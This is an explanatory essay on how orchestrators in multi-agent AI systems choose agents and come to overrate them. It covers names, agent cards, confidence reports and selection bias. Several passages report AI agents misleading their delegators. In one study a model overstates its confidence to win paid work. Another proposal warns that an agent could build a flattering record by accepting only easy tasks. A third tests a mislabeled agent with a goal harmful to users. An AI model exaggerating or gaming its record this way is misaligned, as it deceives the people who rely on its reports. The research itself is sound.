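# Assigning work to overrated agents in multi-agent AI systems

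## How an orchestrator decides which agent gets a subtask

A multi-agent AI system divides a job among several AI agents. Each agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with its prompt and the tools it may use. An orchestrator splits the job into subtasks, assigns each one to an agent, and combines the results. The orchestrator is often a language model too, but it can also be an ordinary program. This arrangement is now routine in programming tools. In March 2026, the developer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven that support "subagents", the usual name for agents directed by a main agent.

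To assign work well, the orchestrator must estimate how good each agent is, and that estimate can be wrong. If it overrates an agent, it will give that agent subtasks that another agent would have been more likely to complete.

### One job from request to result

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a useful example because Anthropic documents nearly every step. Suppose a user asks it to find and fix the slow parts of a program. The main model, Claude, acts as orchestrator and first splits the job into a search and a fix. The fix depends on what the search finds, so the two run in sequence. Independent investigations, such as one of the login code and one of the database code, could run at the same time.

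Claude then chooses a subagent for each subtask. A small text file defines each subagent, and its only required fields are a name and a description of when to use the subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude compares these descriptions with the user's request and the current context. Users can add a phrase such as "use proactively" to a description to encourage Claude to give that subagent more work, but the phrase doesn't affect how well the subagent does it. The subagent's model is a separate choice. A setting on the user's machine takes priority, then a model that Claude picks for that one call, then the model in the subagent's file. If none of these applies, the subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation.

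A subagent starts without seeing any of the conversation so far. Claude writes it a message summarising the task, and it works from that message, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. It sends back a summary of its work, not the full log. To guard against smuggled instructions, Claude Code scans this summary for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. The scan doesn't check whether the work is right, so someone has to run the program's tests or send a second subagent to verify the first one's findings. Claude then merges the summaries into an answer or passes the relevant parts to the next subagent.

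The last step, recording the result, is limited. A subagent can keep a memory directory across sessions, which Anthropic suggests filling with codebase patterns, debugging insights and architectural decisions. These notes may well improve the subagent's work, but they don't record how often it succeeded. A preference about which agent gets work can also persist without such a record. In July 2026 Willison (2026) told Claude Code to use its judgement in picking a lower-power model for coding tasks, and the tool saved the instruction as a memory file for that project.

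Other systems handle delegation differently. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, the app developer Groth (2026) describes running one Codex orchestrator per project, which delegates all the work. In the "agent teams" of Anthropic's Claude Code, agents can claim work from a shared list, so they make part of the choice themselves.

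### What the choice can rest on

The crudest way to assign a subtask is by the model's name. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Perplexity Computer, a general-purpose agent product, was coordinating 19 models, including Google's Gemini for deep research and xAI's Grok for speed on light tasks. Careful testing may be behind a list like that, but once the list exists, the orchestrator chooses by name.

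A self-description gives more detail than a name. The subagent files above are one form, and a more formal one is the agent card, a machine-readable file in which a provider lists an agent's name and skills and explains how to reach it. The term comes from A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different makers could work together. The party that wants the work usually writes the card, and there is evidence that both names and descriptions can mislead.

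An orchestrator could record each agent's past results and consult them before assigning a subtask. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider central registries that list agents' skills, past activity and completion rates. They think registries are unlikely to scale, and prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for tasks and the delegator verifies their skills through digital certificates. They also distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, the private threshold that a particular delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

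Any such record depends on being able to tell success from failure. Perhaps the most useful suggestion from Tomašev and colleagues is "contract-first decomposition", in which the orchestrator delegates a subtask only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective or too costly to check, the orchestrator should split the subtask further until the pieces match the available checks, such as automated unit tests. That would suit much programming work, but it is less clear how to split a literature review into pieces that each have a clear right answer.

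Remembered episodes fall between descriptions and statistics. The orchestrator keeps notes on particular past runs, or a digest of them, and reads these before it chooses an agent. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried this with "model cards". A language model reads the trace of a single subagent's run and notes the strengths and weaknesses it observed, with instructions to focus on the subagent's actual behaviour rather than its advertised capabilities. The researchers then condense these notes into a profile of each model.

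Finally, a trained router can replace the orchestrator's judgement. *Optimal-Agent-Selection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that uses a language model of 86 million parameters to turn the current state of the problem into a vector, a list of numbers. A larger model has already done the same for each agent's private knowledge. The router gives the next step to the agent whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the state's, meaning that the two point most nearly in the same direction. Training pulls the state's vector towards that of the agent that led to the best outcome and away from the others. On a task of predicting where hospital patients go after discharge, with Llama 3.1 70B as the agents' model, the router reached 64.0% accuracy against 59.6% for a random order of agents, using about a tenth of the tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill).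 Each agent in these tests held different information about the case, so the router was learning which agent held what information more than which agents were competent.

Judging by the products' documentation, orchestrators in 2026 choose agents mainly by their names and written descriptions. Codex, for instance, weighs intelligence, speed and price when it picks a model, and OpenAI provides guidance for each model. More products now use memory files, but these mostly hold notes and instructions. Routers that learn to choose among agents, and records of each agent's success rate on each kind of task, appear more often in research papers than in the products' documentation.

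### How well current models assign and merge work

Gao and colleagues set out to measure orchestration separately from the ability to do the task. The orchestrating model could not use tools or answer by itself, and the researchers hid part of the task from it. It had to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool of six smaller ones, using descriptions the researchers had written from public information. They ran ten orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each.

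When all orchestrators had the same helpers available, average scores ranged from 50.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 down to 25.2 for Qwen3-30b-a3b, a small open model. The orchestrator therefore matters a great deal, although these scores combine splitting the task, choosing agents and merging results. To assess each stage separately, the researchers had a language model read the traces and grade each one from 0 to 100. Merging received the lowest grades, especially among the weaker orchestrators, which were better at starting and assigning subtasks than at combining the results.

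That is only limited evidence of good assignment, because the grading rubric rewards an orchestrator for consulting the model descriptions and choosing in line with them. An orchestrator that faithfully followed a wrong description could score well. The grades agree fairly closely with a human annotator's (a correlation of 0.77 for delegation), but this doesn't solve the problem, because they measure the quality of the orchestrator's actions, not whether another model would have done better.

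In a second, more direct test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of notes from earlier runs on the benchmark: general workflows, short tactical tips, and the experience-based model cards. On root cause analysis, where the system must work out why a piece of software failed, the score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 with all three, but only to 12.6 without the model cards. Across four tasks, removing the cards lowered the score by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. Repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the ranking of the three is not very reliable. Still, orchestrators seem to choose better when they have seen how the helpers behave than when they have only read about them.

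### Overrating, and when it costs anything

A task type is a class of subtasks similar enough for one success rate to describe an agent's ability on them. The agent's true success rate, q, is the probability that it completes a subtask of that type correctly. Its reputation score, r, is the orchestrator's estimate of q. The orchestrator may store this score as a number, or the score may only be implicit in its choices. Overrating is the difference r − q. Tomašev and colleagues call for "trust calibration", meaning trust in line with an agent's true capabilities, which in effect means keeping this difference near zero.

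Agent A succeeds at a given type of task 60% of the time, and agent B 40%. If the orchestrator wrongly gives B all 1,000 subtasks of that type, it can expect about 400 successes instead of about 600 from A. This loss of 200 is its regret, the number of expected successes lost compared with always choosing the best agent.

Overrating alone does not produce regret. Suppose the orchestrator always picks the agent with the higher score:

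| Score of A (true rate 0.60) | Score of B (true rate 0.40) | Who gets the work | Successes lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | A | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | B | 200 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | B | 200 |

Suppose the accurate scores are 0.60 for agent A and 0.40 for agent B. If the orchestrator scores them 0.60 and 0.55, it overestimates B by 0.15 but still gives the subtask to A, the better agent. It also picks A if it scores them 0.90 and 0.70, which overestimates both by 0.30. If it scores them 0.60 and 0.65, B is overrated in the sense that matters, because its inflated score wins it a subtask that A should have had. B also gets the subtask if the scores are 0.35 and 0.40, but in that case B's score is accurate and A's is too low.

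In general, B displaces A when B's overrating exceeds A's by more than the true gap between them, here 0.20. An orchestrator can therefore easily misrank agents of similar ability, but it loses little by doing so. A large loss on a subtask requires a large error in at least one agent's score.

Scores also mislead when they combine different types of subtask. Suppose B succeeds on 90% of subtasks of a second type, where A again manages 60%. If the two types are equally common, B's overall rate is 65% and A's is 60%. An orchestrator that keeps one score per agent will send everything to B. It then overrates B by 25 percentage points on the first type and underrates B by 25 points on the second, even though the overall figure is accurate. Real models are uneven in this way. When Gao and colleagues ran the six helper models alone, Doubao-seed-1-6-flash ranked first by a narrow margin at answering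 questions over many documents and last at writing long texts.

Notes from the wrong type of task can leave an orchestrator worse off than having no notes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator, notes from earlier web-search runs raised the web-search score from 19.1 to 23.6, while notes from the many-documents task lowered it to 11.4. Those notes included workflows and tips as well as model cards, so the cards may not have caused the drop. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could deliberately exploit the same weakness by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks to build a record that looks better than its ability. They propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of credentials for specific skills, signed by other agents.

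### Seeing only the chosen agent's results

Running both A and B on every subtask would show which is better, but the orchestrator would need 2,000 runs to get 1,000 results. After 1,000 subtasks, it would have about 600 successes from A and 400 from B, enough to settle their ranking. Even without duplicated work, multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. When agents work in sequence, there are also many more options to compare. Wang and colleagues count every possible order of every possible selection of agents, with each agent acting at most once, which gives 325 sequences for five agents and nearly ten million for ten. They prune most of these even when preparing training data on problems with known answers.

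A working orchestrator normally runs only the agent it has chosen and sees only that agent's result, which is called selective feedback. If it scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.65, it gives B the work. B then succeeds on about 40% of its subtasks, so if the orchestrator checks the results honestly, B's score will fall and A will take over fairly soon. If the scores instead start at 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B, B performs exactly as expected and the results don't contradict the choice. A's score stays at 0.35 because A never gets a subtask that could show that this score is too low, so B's early lead can turn into lock-in.

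An orchestrator can correct such errors by exploring, which means giving some work to an agent that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. Sending 50 of the 1,000 subtasks to the lower-scoring agent loses about 10 successes if that agent is B and gains about 10 if it is A. With 50 results, the standard error on a success rate of 0.60 is about 7 percentage points, which is easily small enough to show that a score of 0.35 was wrong.

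## Names, self-descriptions and first impressions as evidence of ability

An orchestrator that has never tried its agents still has to pick one. It bases its first reputation scores on what it can see in advance: an agent's name and maker, its provider's description of what it can do, how quickly it responds, and perhaps a few past runs. These cues can be useful. If models from a well-known company do succeed more often, the orchestrator can use the name in place of dozens of test runs. But a cue can also raise an agent's score without raising its success rate, and an orchestrator with no results of its own can't tell when this has happened.

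### Choosing from names, profiles and measured results

Gao, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *DecisionBench* (May 2026). Each of 11 models from seven vendors, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served in turn as the orchestrator, with the other ten available as agents. The orchestrator could do a task alone or hand part of it to an agent by name. The 425 tasks came from three existing benchmarks: GAIA, a set of research-style questions that need tools; τ-bench, in which the model serves a customer while following company policy; and BFCL, which checks whether a model makes the right function calls. Running every task with each orchestrator under five conditions gave 23,375 task runs.

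To find out which agent was best at what, the researchers ran every model on a fifth of the benchmarks' tasks, which they kept out of the main test. A rule-based program labelled the steps of these runs by skill, using seven categories such as numerical computation and information retrieval, which gave each model a pass rate for each skill. In the main test, the program inferred the main skill required by each piece of work an orchestrator delegated. The researchers then checked whether the chosen agent had the highest earlier pass rate on that skill.

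The conditions differed in what the orchestrator could learn about the agents. In one, it saw only their names. In three others, its prompt described every agent, and it could also look up fuller profiles. One set of profiles came from a curator who compiled vendors' claims and public leaderboard results. Another gave pass rates and costs from the preliminary runs. For the third, two outside language models read those runs and described each agent's strengths and weaknesses. In the last condition, the orchestrator could look up the measured statistics, but its prompt did not describe the agents.

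| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | Share that went to the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Curated public claims, in the prompt and on request | 227 | 7.5% |
| Written summaries by two models, in the prompt and on request | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured statistics, in the prompt and on request | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured statistics, on request only | 122 | 29.5% |

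A random pick among ten agents would find the best one about 10% of the time, so names gave the orchestrators only a small advantage. Curated claims did worse than names alone. Orchestrators given these claims picked the best agent in 7.5% of 227 delegations, a sample too small to distinguish that rate from random choice. Claude Opus 4.7's profile, for example, could mislead an orchestrator about its skill at tool calls. It cited the vendor's report of a leading score on a public test, although the curator added that earlier versions had been strong rather than the best. Opus ranked fifth of the 11 models on that skill in the preliminary runs.

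Measured statistics helped more, but orchestrators that could look up the pass rates used to define the best agent still chose that agent in fewer than a third of delegations. Some of their other choices may have been sensible, because the profiles also listed costs and the instructions told them to consider cost. Orchestrators did better when the statistics were available only on request. Gao, Wang and colleagues suspect that a list in the prompt encourages a model to go by familiar names instead of reading the profiles. But orchestrators delegated about half as often when they had to request the statistics, perhaps only in the clearer cases, and the 9-point gap could be due to chance because the samples were small.

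The "best agent" is itself uncertain. Opus ranked fifth for tool calls with 41 passes out of 52, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 points, so models a few points apart could easily swap ranks in a second trial. Small samples also distort rankings systematically, as the next section explains. In the four conditions with profiles, 83% of the scored delegations carried the tool-call label, the program's default. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often orchestrators picked the one or two models that led on that skill. The table also covers only about a third of the delegations that the reported rates imply, probably because the rest had no skill label. The researchers ran each condition once, and a few busy orchestrators account for much of the data.

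Better choices of agent did not improve results overall. Average task quality in the four conditions with profiles stayed within about one percentage point of the names-only condition, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One likely reason is that orchestrators seldom delegated. With names only, they delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, 0.17 times on BFCL and 0.02 times on τ-bench. Profiles mostly lowered these rates, for example to 0.19 on GAIA with statistics on request. At that rate, sending another 15% of delegations to the best agent would change the choice in only about 3 of every 100 tasks. Even if the new agent were 20 points better, which is the gap between A and B, that would add about 0.6 successes per 100 tasks, far too few to detect here.

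The researchers also estimated how much perfect delegation could gain. They assumed that every orchestrator gave each whole task to the agent with the best earlier pass rate on the relevant skill, and that the agent matched that rate. Average scores would then rise from 40.7% to 67.5% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 84.8% on τ-bench and from 53.6% to 84.9% on BFCL, gains of 15 to 31 points. This bound is optimistic, because agents that lacked context might do worse than before. If they reached only 70% of their earlier rates, the gains would shrink to between 6 and 19 points. Much of the gap comes from weak orchestrators that kept the work themselves. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 17% on GAIA when it saw only the agents' names, against a ceiling of 80%. The estimate therefore includes points lost by not delegating as well as points lost by choosing the wrong agent. An orchestrator that keeps work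 it usually fails at may be overrating itself.

### Why names carry so much weight

Several orchestrators in DecisionBench chose models from their own vendor more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.5 sent about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model, where random choice would have sent about 5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which made 594 delegations each, chose their own vendor's models about 50% more often than chance. The Claude models showed no preference for their own vendor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor less often than chance. These figures don't prove bias, because the researchers compared them with random choice and not with the agents' ability, and GPT-5.4 might have been a good choice. Orchestrators from other vendors also sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic and Google models.

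Research on how language models choose products, hotels and articles helps explain how a name can influence a choice, although it doesn't involve choosing agents. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web and select items for a user. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

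Those items could have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the researchers also swapped the site names without changing the text. The name itself affected the choice, since every model selected the same text more often under a preferred name, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points depending on the model and the type of item.

A model can learn to prefer a name from a correlation that was real in its training data. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. Something similar could happen with the names of AI models, since text on the internet contains plenty of praise for some of them. A new agent has no such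 history of praise, while a new version of a famous model may benefit from praise for its predecessor.

Names also matter more when other information is missing. Five models chose between two products with no stated price. When both had the same acceptable price, the preferred shop's share fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the shop had no relation to the price made almost no difference. An orchestrator choosing between agents with no records is in much the same position, and uses the name in place of the missing information. If these findings carry over, a few measured results would help more than an instruction to be impartial.

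Names can still be useful evidence for an orchestrator in some cases. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different named sources. When the models recommended papers, they picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine, but only 19% if it was computer vision. An orchestrator should use names in roughly this way, giving them a different weight for each type of task. The researchers also found less sensible patterns, such as some models favouring news accounts with fewer followers, and prompting models to disregard the source mostly failed.

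A label can even outweigh a track record that the model has been shown. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten past predictions from a "human expert" and ten from an "algorithm", along with the true outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each label belonged to the better predictor in half the trials. The models then bet on one of the two for the next prediction. A model that followed the record would have bet on each label equally often, but the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance, and favoured it less strongly on other tasks. When asked directly, without any record, the same models gave human experts higher trust ratings. An orchestrator's stated opinion of its agents may therefore be a poor guide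 to the scores implied by its choices. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at reading a short record.

### Changing, hiding and certifying labels

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests what happens when agents are mislabeled. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator has four agents, one of which has a goal that could harm the user. Depending on the task, the orchestrator sees each agent's model name, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and these labels may be false.

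Across eight orchestrators, reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which they gave the risky agent work from 62.3% to 77.7%. Swapping model names raised it from 64.2% to 79.1%, while reversing the tiers had little overall effect on which agents got work. The family reversal also raised how often the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response, from 25.9% to 74.6%. The rates for giving work and obtaining responses are hard to reconcile, since an agent that gets work would normally return something. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The direction of these effects is safer to rely on than their size.

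TrustFork also found that when the four agents came from different model families, the one that actually belonged to the orchestrator's family received about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even share. This is consistent with GPT-5.5's behavior in DecisionBench.

With MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 results. The researchers compared eight measures of failure in each of three harnesses, the software that connects an orchestrator to its agents and tools. Failures to notice a risk, for instance, fell by 6 to 9 points, but harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Tasks also took longer with the labels hidden, most of all in one harness, where the average time rose from 153 to 270 seconds.

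Certifying the labels as genuine improved only 11 of the 24 results, and harm at the end of the task rose in all three harnesses, though in one of them only from 16.7 to 16.9. The test covered only one orchestrator, so it isn't conclusive, but the result makes sense because an orchestrator may treat proof of which model an agent is as a reason to trust its work. The certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose would instead certify specific skills.

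Hiding model names may also remove useful information, since the 14.2% figure in DecisionBench suggests that names carry some. The loss is small when the orchestrator has measured results to use instead, but larger when it has nothing else.

### What agents claim about themselves

A self-description should be more informative than a name, but the common format, the A2A agent card, omits the figure an orchestrator most needs. According to *LDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for delegating work between AI models, none of the card's seven fields gives a success rate. As *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out, a skill is either on the card or not, so a reliable agent and "a confident overclaimer" publish the same advertisement. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only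 an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market.

If A and B both list "repairs failing tests" as a skill, their cards give the orchestrator no reason to prefer A. Better search doesn't solve this. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification of infrastructure for finding agents, warns that a match between a request and a description can't prove that the agent has the skill. *LDP* would add a quality score between 0 and 1 for each capability. Honest scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B could distinguish them, but B's provider could also write 0.9.

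Some orchestrators may discount unsupported claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought meals or building work from AI agents representing businesses. In one experiment, some businesses added invented awards or customer numbers to their descriptions. These claims had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and two small open models more often paid the businesses that made them. An orchestrator that discounts implausible claims may still not know an agent's true success rate. If an agent that succeeds 40% of the time claimed 70%, the claim would be plausible and much harder to catch.

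An orchestrator might instead ask each agent how confident it is about the particular subtask. This could be better than a fixed score, since even a weak agent does well on some subtasks. But an agent that gains from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this as a repeated game between an agent and a user who can delegate a task or do it personally. The user is in the orchestrator's position.

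Success is worth r to the user. Doing the task personally always succeeds but costs effort e, while delegating costs a smaller fee c and may fail. If the agent's chance of success is ρ, delegating is worth rρ − c on average and doing the task personally is worth r − e. The user should therefore delegate when

ρ > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose success is worth 10, effort costs 6 and the fee is 1. The user should delegate if the chance of success is above 50%, so they should delegate to A, which averages 60%, but not to B, which averages 40%. But the agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds, so B benefits if the user overestimates its chance of success.

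In the game, the agent knows whether its chance of success on the current task is high or low, and can report either. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and sees a result only after delegating. Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The prospect of future work can still limit exaggeration, because a user who suspects bluffing will hold a failure against the agent.

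The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 98% of tasks where its chance was high, but also on 56% of those where its chance was low. If the two kinds of task were equally common, about 36% of its confident reports would be for tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

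The model had to estimate its own chances of correctly answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, its stated confidence averaged 82%, but only 73% of its answers were right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Outside the game, it averaged 28.5 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, compared with 13.9 points inside the game.

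An orchestrator couldn't restore the lost difference between reports for good and bad answers by subtracting 19 points from every report. The researchers calculated that exaggeration in the first experiment made a trusting user lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation, and that even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss. The user was a simulated rule and the prompt made fees an explicit goal, so the result applies best to markets where agents compete for paid work. Subagents inside a programming tool earn no such fee, but the model's ordinary overconfidence of about 10 points could still put an agent ahead of a slightly better one that reports its chances accurately.

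### The first agent to answer

An orchestrator can choose an agent because it replied first, without comparing it with the others. In Magentic Marketplace, assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never took the third. GPT-4.1 accepted later proposals most often, but when hiring contractors it still took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. With three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, although the small model Qwen3-4B favoured the third.

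Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants settled for the first acceptable offer without really comparing. If the competing proposals were as alike as the businesses in the search test, this did the customer no harm, and waiting would only have wasted time. The habit does harm when the offers differ in quality. If A and B are equally likely to answer first and the orchestrator always takes the first answer, it can expect 500 successes from 1,000 subtasks, compared with 600 if it always chose A. If B is faster and answers first 80% of the time, the expected total falls to 440. Answering first can bring a small, quick model extra work, just as a high reputation score would, and this advantage can last even if the orchestrator never misjudges the model's ability.

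The assistants' purchases also became less valuable to their customers when the number of search results rose from three to 100. The value fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads an assistant to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which may reply first. The models date from 2025 and nobody in the market learned from earlier purchases, so the figures may not describe current orchestrators. In any case, a fairly simple remedy is to have a program collect all the proposals and shuffle them before showing any to the orchestrator.

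### Memorable successes

An orchestrator with a few stored episodes has some real evidence, but those episodes may not be a fair sample. People face a similar problem when they judge from memory how common something is. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "availability heuristic" to the common shortcut of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things are generally easier to recall, but it fails when something else makes an example memorable.

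In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names and judged whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. Other participants tried to recall the names and remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the less famous ones.

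The same error can enter an orchestrator's memory when it decides what to save. Suppose A has succeeded at 30 of 50 subtasks and B at 20 of 50. The orchestrator writes notes on one in ten ordinary runs, but it writes up half of B's successes because they happen to be spectacular. It then has notes on 3 successes and 2 failures for A, and 10 successes and 3 failures for B. A's success rate in the notes is 60%, which is correct, but B's is 77% when its real rate is 40%. The orchestrator therefore overrates B by 37 points and gives it the work, even though every note is true. Memory files that collect insights or lessons, as those in current programming tools do, could easily produce this kind of sample.

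It is unclear whether a vivid account also sways a language model more than a dull one based on the same record. DecisionBench offers a loose comparison between written summaries, which described particular episodes, such as Opus handling a question about a marathon runner, and measured profiles, which gave counts. Orchestrators found the best agent in 15.5% of delegations with the summaries and 20.8% with the profiles. The difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't isolate vividness, because the profiles also displayed the pass rates that the researchers used for scoring. By contrast, SwarmBench's model cards, also drawn from individual runs, seemed to help orchestrators, but that experiment doesn't isolate vividness either.

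A cleaner test would give two agents the same tally of successes and failures, describe one agent's successes in dramatic detail and the other's in a line each, and then swap the descriptions. If the orchestrator gave the next subtask to whichever agent had the dramatic descriptions, it would be showing something like the availability heuristic. Orchestrators can address selective saving before anyone runs that test, by logging every result, including routine failures, and keeping the tally next to the descriptions.

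## Why the agent with the best record tends to be overrated

Suppose an orchestrator avoids all the problems described so far. It ignores names and self-descriptions, tests every agent, and logs every result, including the dull failures. Each agent's reputation score is now its observed success rate, which is an unbiased estimate, meaning that if the tests were repeated many times, the scores would average out to the agent's true success rate. The highest-scoring agent's true success rate will still tend to be lower than its score, because the orchestrator picked it for scoring high and luck helps make a score high.

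### Ten equal agents

Suppose an orchestrator tests ten agents on ten tasks each, and every agent has a true success rate of 0.7. Any one agent has only a 2.8% chance of completing all ten tasks, but the chance that at least one of the ten agents does so is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25%. The same calculation for lower scores shows that the top score is 0.90 in 55% of trials and 0.80 in 19%.

The best observed score therefore averages about 0.90, and the orchestrator overrates the agent with that score by about 0.20. The lowest-scoring agent averages 0.47, so the orchestrator underrates it by even more.

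The gap depends on the number of agents and the number of tests. The table gives the average overrating of the winner when every agent's true rate is 0.7:

| Agents compared | 10 tests each | 100 tests each | 1,000 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

More tests narrow the gap between the winner's score and its true ability, but slowly. The random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the gap takes roughly four times as many. Adding agents widens the gap. An orchestrator with 1,000 test runs overrates the winner by 0.07 if it spreads them over ten agents and by 0.29 if it spreads them over a hundred.

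If all the agents are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the orchestrator chooses. Overrating the winner does harm when the orchestrator compares it with an agent that has a longer record. Suppose an eleventh agent has completed 80% of several thousand subtasks. In about 80% of trials, the best of the ten newcomers scores 0.90 or more, so the orchestrator assigns it the work. The orchestrator then gets 10 fewer successes per 100 subtasks than it would have with the eleventh agent.

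The same thing happens on a smaller scale with agents A and B, whose true rates are 0.60 and 0.40. If the orchestrator tests each on ten subtasks, B scores higher about 13% of the time. In those cases, B's score averages 0.58 and A's averages 0.42, nearly the reverse of their true rates. With 50 subtasks each, B scores higher less than 2% of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that someone who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

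The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes one line. Let w be the agent with the highest score and b the agent with the highest true success rate. As before, r is an agent's score and q its true rate. Then

r_w − q_w ≥ r_w − q_b ≥ r_b − q_b.

The first step holds because b's true rate is at least as high as w's, and the second because w's score is at least as high as b's. The last expression averages zero because b's score is unbiased and the tests don't affect which agent is b. So the winner's average overrating can't be negative, and it is positive whenever luck can put another agent ahead of b.

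The winning agent is overrated most when all the agents are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values were evenly spaced. If the spacing equals the standard deviation of the estimates, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. At twice that spacing, the average shortfall is 0.21 standard deviations and the choice is right 92% of the time. The original paper gave shortfalls of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed the error and showed that the shortfall shrinks more slowly with spacing than first reported. For three agents with true rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and about 20 tests each, the corrected figures imply that the orchestrator overrates the winner by roughly 5 percentage points.

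The curse is weaker when estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equal options, each equally likely to be estimated too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, the chance falls to 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. This is a good reason to test all agents on the same tasks, since an unusually hard batch will then lower every agent's score instead of just one.

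The curse also affects DecisionBench's estimate of the gain from perfect delegation, which used the leading agents' earlier pass rates without correcting them. If the ten available agents had been equally good at tool calls, the leader's rate would have been about 9 points too high. The agents probably did differ, so the real inflation is likely smaller, but some of the estimated gain is due to luck and wouldn't repeat.

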